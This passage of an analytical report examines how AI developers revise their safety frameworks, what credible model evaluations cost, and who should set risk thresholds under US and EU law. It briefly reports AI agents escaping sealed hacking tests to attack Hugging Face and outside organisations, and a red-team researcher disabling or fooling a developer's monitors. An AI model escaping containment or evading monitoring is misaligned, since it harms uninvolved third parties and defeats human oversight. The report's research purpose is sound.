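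These measures are stricter than what came before, but they were changes in practice. Critics couldn't judge the new framework in August because OpenAI had announced it without releasing a text. In July, the Future of Life Institute had already listed four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. All four were among the eight companies that METR had credited in December 2025 with having conditions for halting development.

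Google DeepMind's revision broadened what its framework covers. Version 3.0 sets thresholds for misuse, for automating AI research and for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the danger that OpenAI had stopped tracking. The Future of Life Institute welcomes the wider coverage, and suggests that approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU prompted the recent wave of fuller frameworks. But it accuses Google DeepMind of backsliding on its pause commitments, and says it is unclear who inside the company could stop a release that the executives wanted.

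### How much freedom should a company keep?

Companies need to be able to revise their early rules because they write them by guessing about models that don't exist yet, and a wrong guess can direct their effort at the wrong danger. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as a reason for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, it had decided that the levels of ability it had in mind didn't require those safeguards, and that a model reaching those levels should prompt further testing instead.

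Outside experts have supported part of this case. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about early-warning gaps are also a reason to question a fixed sixfold margin. But they proposed halting development, whereas Anthropic dropped the figure.

A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until it has a promising model that it can't show to be safe. The argument against flexibility is that the people who can rewrite the promise have the strongest reason to do so at that point. By then, others may have relied on the promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

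Anthropic paused in November 2026 and, according to Scripps News, introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research their successors. Amodei, the chief executive, called the delays costly. They support the new policy by showing that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long. A pledge matters most when a company would prefer to continue, and a voluntary pause isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

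Rules that depend on what competitors do can also weaken together. Suppose company A promises to be slightly safer than B, and B promises to be slightly safer than C. If C drops its safeguards, B can relax, and then A can too, without either breaking its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns of this collective weakening because several companies already measure their risk against that of their rivals.

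Legal enforcement can make a rule harder to ignore, but it may discourage a company from writing a strong one. Under a California law, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. This separation lets it set more ambitious rules in the Preparedness Framework but also leaves it freer to change them.

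### What outside graders can detect

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by copying what their competitors already promise. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

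Loosening is hard to detect when a framework doesn't state its risk limits as numbers. If a company had promised to keep the yearly chance of a given disaster below one in 10,000, a change to one in 1,000 would be obvious. But a company that had promised only to keep the risk "acceptable" could allow the same increase without editing its framework.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues show which commitments appear in a document, not how good they are or whether the company keeps them. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Campos, is also an author of the study. Publishing the reason for every score reduces these problems because a company can then contest any score.

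The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert opinion. For its Summer 2026 index, a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the Institute averaged their grades. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

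Some of those grades are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute says that Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no published framework and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, yet DeepSeek received a lower grade than the other two. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the panel disagreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and the Astra rating.

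Neither exercise is a good way to detect weakened promises. Less than three months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it 34 per cent. In the Institute's index, the company's overall grade was C+ both before and after it dropped the pause pledge, even though the panel criticised the change. An average over many indicators can stay the same when a company drops the one commitment that would have stopped a release.

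### Making a loosening visible

The easiest safeguard is to keep a complete version history. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of the revisions. It lists none for version 3.0, the largest change and the one readers need the most help with. Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would be nearly unreadable. A table showing whether the company kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would be more useful.

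Similarly, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal after the company completes or changes it, so outsiders can check whether the company met the goal it set or an easier one. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The record may soon be tested again, since Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

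A stated reason for a revision is most useful when someone could prove it wrong. M's company could support "novices fail even with twice this much help" with a trial, and a biologist could dispute it, whereas "we need more flexibility" could justify any change. The company should also disclose whether any current or forthcoming model would have broken the old rule, because its motives deserve the most scrutiny in that case.

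Outside review would be more useful if it came before a change took effect. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The Trust can order an outside review of a Risk Report, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. Neither arrangement requires an outsider to examine a proposed loosening. A company could tighten a rule immediately but wait 60 days before loosening one, while independent reviewers publish their opinion. In an emergency it could loosen a rule sooner, but the old rule would return automatically unless the reviewers agreed to the change.

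Finally, the company can apply the old and new rules to the same models. Suppose it replaces the threshold of 35 per cent on its old virology test with 15 per cent on the harder one. Model M scored 38 per cent on the old test and 12 per cent on the new one, so it needed extra protections under the old rule but wouldn't need them under the new one. On the scale that links the two tests, 15 per cent on the new test corresponds to about 44 per cent on the old, so the company has raised its threshold by about nine percentage points. It may have a good reason for the increase, but it has to explain what that reason is.

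Anthropic could have done the same in February 2026 by publishing its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 under both the old research threshold and the new one. When a revision changes the consequence of crossing a threshold instead of the threshold itself, there is nothing to retest, but a company can list each time the old rule required a delay and say whether the new rule would have required one too. For a pledge that has never come into force, it can use hypothetical cases, starting with the one it would least like to face, in which it can't show that its model is safe and a rival is about to release a similar one.

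## What does a credible evaluation programme cost?

When M's company applies an old rule and a new one to the same models, it may pay for some tests twice. Compute is the easiest cost to look up, because AI providers publish their prices. But the company also needs people to write tasks, attempt them for comparison, attack the safeguards and read the logs. It needs a secure place to run the tests and enough time to finish them before release.

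### Running and grading the tests

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes shared evaluation data, published an accounting of test costs on Hugging Face. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents under standard conditions. HAL tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. From that total, the Coalition extrapolates that running the full set eight times would cost $320,000.

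Individual runs can cost far more or less than the average. One pass through the GAIA research questions cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model, the scaffold and the token allowance. Some of the spread comes from token prices, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The set-up around the model also has an effect. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations on identical tasks, found a 33-fold difference in cost.

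Grading can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. About $8,000 of that pays for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for a small AI model that grades the work. Grading with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $16,600, more than the rest of the evaluation. If people graded the benchmark's 8,316 criteria at one minute each and $150 an hour, grading would cost about $21,000. The small model saves money only if its marks are accurate, and people have to check a sample of them to find out.

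OpenAI also made a version of PaperBench for groups that can't afford the full one. It costs about $4,200 because nobody runs the agent's code, so it can show that an agent writes plausible experiments but not that they work.

### Paying for people

People still have to write the tasks. In November 2026 METR updated its time-horizon work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. As part of the update, it asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update took a sizeable team, with eleven contributors listed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

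Testers also need *human baselines*, records of how well or how fast skilled people do the same tasks. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, each with an eight-hour limit, and a baseline of 71 expert attempts. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $85,000 at $150 an hour. Running one agent on the same seven problems costs $140 to $840 in computing hardware, plus tokens. Testers can reuse a baseline for every model, but they need new ones when models become too capable for the existing tasks. At the same hourly rate, having three people each spend 40 hours on one long task costs $18,000.

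METR assumed the rate of $150 an hour in a study that found a cheaper kind of baseline. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for every 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The interviews meant METR didn't have to hire anyone to repeat years of work, but two people's recollections are less reliable than timed attempts.

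Trials with human participants need far more hours. In the virology trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people had 39 four-hour sessions each, or nearly 24,000 hours if everyone attended every session. At an assumed $20 an hour, the participants' time would cost about $480,000, excluding laboratories, supplies and assessors. In a trial with 250 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting a doubling, participants' time would cost about $1.6 million at the same hourly rate and number of hours per person.

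### A budget for one field

Suppose M's company tests hacking with 78 tasks, the number in AISI's token study, and makes five attempts at each, for a total of 390 attempts. At $4 per million tokens, the bill is $3,900 if every attempt uses 2.5 million tokens and $78,000 if every attempt uses 50 million.

The table adds staff costs. The salary is the highest METR has advertised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The hourly rate is METR's, and the hours and team sizes are invented.

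| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 390 attempts at 50 million tokens | $78,000 |
| Human baselines | Three people per task, four hours each on average, $150 an hour | $140,400 |
| Expert red team | Three people for four 40-hour weeks, $150 an hour | $72,000 |
| Staff | Four people for three months at $503,000 a year | $503,000 |
| Total | | $793,400 |

With the smaller token allowance, the total would be $719,300. Using twenty times as many tokens therefore adds only about 10 per cent to the budget, or 16 per cent if staff cost half as much. A company that has already paid for the staff saves little by testing with a small allowance, and it risks missing the hardest tasks.

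The $78,000 could be too low or too high. Output tokens cost more than input tokens (five times as much for Claude Opus 4.1), so an agent that writes a lot will exceed a flat price of $4. But attempts that succeed can stop early, and providers charge less for cached text, which the model has recently processed. An agent resends much of the same history at every step, so caching can save a lot. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, 390 attempts would cost about $3,900, and at its maximum of $60, $23,400.

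The EvalEval Coalition estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so an $800,000 testing budget would add 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. That budget covers only one field and does not include a trial with novices or round-the-clock monitoring. A university group may not be able to afford even the compute, because one expensive pass through GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget.

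### Who has the money and the staff?

METR's funding has grown quickly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR's share was larger than all the contributions it recorded that year.

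If METR had 50 employees and each cost $503,000 a year, $71 million would last less than three years. The true average is presumably lower, and much of METR's compute is free. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the major developers give METR computing credits but no money. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI developers, also accepts credits from them but refuses cash, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits make large tests affordable, but an evaluator that relies on them depends on developers for part of its budget, which may affect its independence.

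More money doesn't automatically produce more evaluators. Business Standard reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because talent, not money, was scarce. METR had around 35 employees then and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. It competes for staff with the companies it tests. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science.

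Close scrutiny of developers soon occupies many of these people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. Six researchers received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*. If METR sent six people to each of the four developers it assessed earlier in the year, it would need 24, about half its staff. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

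Companies can expand faster. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Accenture, a consulting firm, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, but "AI safety" covers much more than testing, so the evaluation budget can't be worked out from this total.

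Headcounts inside the developers are just as hard to interpret. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have 373 full-time safety staff, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched public profiles and web pages, and three of the companies called the estimate too low but didn't offer their own. Even on that estimate, the four companies together have more than seven times as many safety staff as METR has employees. An outside evaluator can't repeat all of a developer's work, so it has to choose which parts to check.

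### Keeping the tests contained

A test of dangerous abilities can do damage if the model gets out of the test environment, as happened at two leading developers in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models also reached the open internet from hacking tests that were meant to be sealed off, then entered the systems of outside organisations, which had not agreed to take part.

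The failures took up the developers' staff time and caused delays. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR took no payment for this work, and later began investigating Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI also paused some frontier training in August. A pause after an incident is sensible, but if testing stops too, the company learns nothing more about its existing models, which people may still be using.

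Monitoring requires someone on duty at all hours, because a company otherwise can't meet a limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes for checking a top-priority alert. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees. At $150 an hour, that costs about $1.3 million a year, more than the whole hacking budget above, though one person can watch many tests at once.

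External evaluators have to protect themselves too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and used about $600,000 of donated credits in three weeks. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) explains that a bug had switched off the password check on a researcher's server. METR was slow to notice partly because its own token use was high and the key had no spending limit, which would have cost almost nothing to set.

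In May, other attackers searched METR's systems for a way to reach frontier models. METR treats both incidents as near-misses and has increased its security spending, hiring a security lead and building an isolated environment for its main systems (METR, 2026). This spending also protects unpublished test questions, which could make later scores meaningless if stolen and leaked.

Stricter containment can make a test less informative. An agent without internet access can't show whether it could publish an app, for example, and a model may infer from an obviously sealed network that it is being tested. Testers can build imitation websites and services, but those take more staff time. For some tasks, it may be better to give the agent limited access to the real internet while a person watches.

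### Time before release

For a developer, the biggest cost of testing may be delay. If M would bring in $10 million a week, a four-week delay would postpone $40 million of sales, about fifty times the hacking budget. The company would recover some of that money later, but the comparison helps explain why an evaluator may get plenty of compute and very little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, while a full sequence of AISI's tests takes well over a month.

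Money can shorten some tests. A company with enough computing capacity can run all 390 hacking attempts at once, and it can hire more people to read the logs. But a larger budget doesn't make cells in a laboratory grow faster, and ten testers with a week each may not find what one would find after two months of learning how a system works.

Governments can also give testers more time by delaying a release, though a delay is much more useful when testers have already planned how to use it. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Hashim cites a report that the delay was partly meant to let the government finish building its testing framework. OpenAI's chief executive hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after a restricted preview. Hashim welcomes the intervention but points out that there were no defined standards for what made a model safe to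 release.

Another option is to assess the developer at regular intervals instead of testing each model just before release. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evidence listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) consists of six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and confidential information about how the companies used their models. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model trying to get past the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the notes made along the way would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

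METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than tests at release for finding out whether models might act against their developers. It also spreads the cost over all the models a company is using, and no launch date depends on the result. But a much more capable model can appear between assessments, so a developer still needs some tests triggered by new models.

### Where testers can save

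Ordinary question sets are the easiest tests to shrink. Researchers cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models, according to Hugging Face. Another project replaced 14,000 questions with 100 chosen using item-response models, and reproduced the full score with an error of about 2 per cent. These reductions are possible because many questions give the same information about the models.

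Testers can shrink agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Each task is a long run with its own random variation, so they can't drop many without losing information. The best available method keeps the tasks that earlier agents passed 30 to 70 per cent of the time, because those separate models most clearly. There is no general way to shrink tests in which agents have to train other models.

These methods preserve rankings, but a safety threshold usually requires an accurate absolute score. Even if M's company already knows that M is better than its predecessor, it still needs to know whether M scores above 35 per cent. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty also discards the hardest ones, which matter most for a threshold. The company could use the smaller test to compare versions of M during training and keep the full test for the release decision.

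A better way to save money on the hacking test is to extend only the attempts that need it. Suppose 60 per cent of the 390 attempts succeed within 2.5 million tokens. The company can stop those and let the other 156 continue to 50 million. It would then pay at most $33,540 instead of $78,000 and lose no information about which tasks the model can solve. This works only where software can recognise a success.

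Testers can also save money by sharing results. One researcher's independent reproduction of HAL's results cost about $46,000, more than the original $40,000. A reproduction is a useful check, but a third group that wants to study the same runs shouldn't have to pay again. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for test logs, and claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. The coalition gives no calculation, and the claim looks wrong for ordinary question sets, since sharing one result between two groups only halves the cost, but it is more plausible for agent tests.

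The most dangerous tests are the hardest to share. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive biological data, hacking data and details of jailbreaks. Software is easier to share. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of tests, and the intended users include at least one government unit.

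The French institute INESIA starts with a simpler saving: leaving out tests that can't affect a decision. According to AISI's summary of its advice, evaluators with limited means should settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should begin with light tests, go deeper only if the results justify it, and report the work's limits.

Suppose M's company is considering a $1.6 million trial with novices. If it intends to add monitoring and refusals whatever the trial shows, the trial can't change the release, and the money would be better spent testing those safeguards. If a good result would lead the company to release M without them, the trial is worth considering. But INESIA's rule can undervalue research that helps others. The trial by Hong and colleagues is useful to many companies and governments, including some whose decisions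 nobody could have named in advance.

### When does more money make a result more reliable?

The case for spending more is strongest when the aim is to reduce chance variation, because more independent questions and repeated runs narrow the error bars by a known amount. Larger token allowances have also revealed hacking skills that tests with smaller ones missed. On other tests, spending more on each attempt has improved scores little or not at all. On a set of web-browsing tasks in HAL's results, one agent scored 40 per cent for $1,577 and another scored 42 per cent for $171. On GAIA, one agent solved 28.5 per cent of the questions for $2,828, while another solved 57.6 per cent for $1,686. Asking models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of HAL's runs.

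Those comparisons show that a tester can spend a lot on a poor set-up, so M's company should try several cheap configurations before it buys many runs with one of them. Because the comparisons involve different models and scaffolds, they don't show that either agent would have done as well with less money.

Repeating runs doesn't fix faults in the test itself. On two of HAL's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40 per cent of runs, and repeating those runs eight times could reproduce the faults. The extra $280,000 for eight repeats would also pay for nearly 1,900 hours of expert time at $150 an hour, or about five minutes for each of the original 21,730 runs. That isn't long enough to read a complicated log, but if software flagged a tenth of the runs as suspicious, an expert could spend nearly an hour on each of those.

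Repeating an evaluation can't make up for missing tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours because there were too few hard tasks. In that case, the money has to pay for people who can write harder ones.

The evidence is thinnest for whole programmes. Accounts of test costs give prices and scores but don't show whether doubling a programme's budget reduces the number of dangerous abilities it misses. Researchers could test this by training a harmless hidden ability into a model and giving independent teams different amounts of money and time to find it. Funding ten teams at $50,000 each would cost $500,000, less than the hacking budget for M.

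## Who should set the tests and the thresholds?

An experiment with hidden abilities could show how much testing it takes to find a danger, but not what level of danger is acceptable. M's company chose its own threshold of 35 per cent. That figure depends on three decisions: how much risk is acceptable, what level of ability corresponds to that risk, and which test shows whether a model has reached that level. Someone well placed to make one of these decisions may be a poor choice for another.

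### Three decisions behind one number

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people a year want to release a pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of managing it without M. If M multiplies that chance by u, the yearly risk that M adds is about

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 × (u − 1)

If the public will accept an added risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, u can be at most 1.5. The company then has to work out which test score corresponds to a 1.5-fold increase and write questions that measure it.

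The 1 in 2,000 figure is a value judgement, and biologists have no more right to make it than anyone else who might die in the outbreak. Intelligence services should estimate the number of would-be attackers. Biologists and people who have run trials with novices can best judge how scores relate to u, and testers know how to write the questions and set the token allowance. A company that announces only "35 per cent" hides these separate judgements, so a critic can't tell whether the dispute is about facts or values.

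Current evidence can't support a calculation this precise. The trial by Hong and colleagues was compatible with AI help multiplying a novice's chances by as much as 2.6, so a similar result for M couldn't show that u was below 1.5. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The priorities still included practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk and clear red lines for loss of control.

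### Acceptable risk

Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people who bear the risk elect them. Developers have the weakest claim, since they profit from a release while outsiders suffer most of the harm. Leaving the decision to developers also affects which harms count. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the bill's definition but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims.

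Some developers want the state to decide. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants regulation modelled on the US aviation authority, with compulsory outside testing for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the authorities could block or reverse a release. Two years earlier, Anthropic had written that it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate.

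Legislators rarely put a number on acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have reduced risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Congress would leave the number to whoever applies that principle. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and could cause an accident costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, an expected loss of $200 billion. No present test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The rule would also let a more useful model be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit aren't the ones at risk.

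### Who knows enough to set thresholds and design tests?

Thresholds and tests need more technical knowledge, which brings other candidates into consideration. The table is a rough comparison.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own models best | Days or weeks | Little | Direct, since a strict rule delays sales |
| Industry bodies | Can pool members' experience | Months | Little | Members share an interest in lenient rules |
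| Standards bodies | Strong on procedure | Often years | Some, if the process is open | Companies often supply the experts |
| Government institutes | Technical staff, possible access to secret intelligence | Weeks or months | Through elected governments | Governments also want their AI industries to succeed |
| Legislators | Little technical knowledge | Often years | Strongest | Lobbying |
| Licensed private verifiers | Varies between firms | Weeks or months | Comes from the licence | The companies they assess usually pay them |
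| International network | Pools several governments' expertise | Months or years | Indirect | National rivalry |

Government institutes seem best placed to set thresholds because they can combine technical skill with information about attackers and don't sell models, but most of what they publish is advice. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a US proposal to authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to write voluntary standards and develop benchmarks. The proposal's supporters include a software industry association and two groups that campaign for AI safety. A voluntary standard can spread quickly when companies and campaigners both support it, but developers that dislike it can ignore it.

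The international network of institutes, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has worked only on testing methods. According to AISI, its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, home to several leading developers, is not a member. The network's guidance for outside testers covers how to run a test but sets no limits on risk. That scope is sensible for such a group because two countries can agree on how to measure M's virology score and still disagree about whether 38 per cent is too high.

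### What the law already decides

The EU has gone furthest in regulating the quality of tests. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The details are in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations, enough staff and compute for long runs and repeats, and elicitation that matches what a realistic misuser could achieve. Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. They review their frameworks at least once a year and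 generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. But each company still defines its own risk tiers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. M's company would still propose the figure of 35 itself, though it would have to defend it to European officials.

American states have mostly regulated disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The state then passed SB 53, the country's first law on frontier developers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the tests and thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and requires developers to report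 serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

Lawmakers changed who would design the tests under California's SB 813 while the bill was still in the legislature. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June 2026 version would have created a seven-member public commission. Two seats were for businesses that develop or use AI, and the others were for an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones, and reviewed them every year.

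Over one summer, the task of designing tests passed from a public commission to private applicants. The version that the governor signed on 9 September has no commission. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instead gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

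Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since named four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. That assessment could be very informative, but the accord doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release if the findings are bad.

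### The division of labour in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would divide the work more explicitly. Congress would define catastrophe and acceptable risk. A new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would still choose their own thresholds. Licensed private verifiers would propose the benchmarks and methods for judging whether a developer's framework and protections were adequate. They would also explain how they would keep those methods current, and report at least every six months. The official could revoke a verifier's licence if technology had made its methods obsolete.

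These duties depend on a company's size. Only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework. The thresholds for needing a verifier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Because a company must meet both conditions, a start-up that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model and earned almost nothing would need neither a framework nor a verifier, even though its model could be as dangerous as any on the market.

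The bill also sets a threshold for suspending a model, which the Commerce Secretary could do if the model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on new findings. This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on those grounds, so an informal request like the one that held back GPT-5.6 in June would no longer be enough. Developers would get a hearing and a chance to appeal. The drawback is that a serious weakness may not seem to pose an imminent risk until there is little time left to fix it.

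The bill's future is uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The July text would stop states from setting their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new session, where her version may have better prospects because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

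### Why a test written into law ages badly

Legislation moves too slowly to set the details of a test. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months, while SB 813 allows nearly 16 months just to publish the criteria for verifiers. If the law had specified the hardest mathematics test available when the governor signed it, that test could have been useless before the system began.

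The FRONTIER Act would take longer. If the Commerce Department used its full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed a verifier immediately, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, until about 18 months after the bill became law. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that period. A test with tasks of up to 16 hours might suit the models available when Congress passed the law, but by the time the test applied, models might be completing tasks that take a person nine working weeks.

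A fixed test also gives developers a fixed target to train for, and legislators would struggle to repair its mistakes. Epoch could correct FrontierMath's faulty problems within weeks. If a statute had required those problems, developers might have had to keep using them until the legislature passed an amendment.

Even a law that contains no tests can include a threshold that goes out of date. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department would review that threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. If better algorithms let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

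The usual answer is to put duties in the statute and methods in documents that experts can update quickly. The EU did this with its AI Act and code of practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model and sponsored SB 813, argues that fixed rules won't work because the technology changes faster than any law.

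The strongest objection to a broad duty is that the people who write the methods decide how much it requires. A requirement to use "state of the art" tests could mean 50 million tokens per task or one million. An agency can change that figure with far less publicity than a legislative vote would attract, and a government that wants faster releases can appoint officials who will lower it. The decision about acceptable risk can then move into a technical annex, where few voters will notice it. Developers also object that they can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the law.

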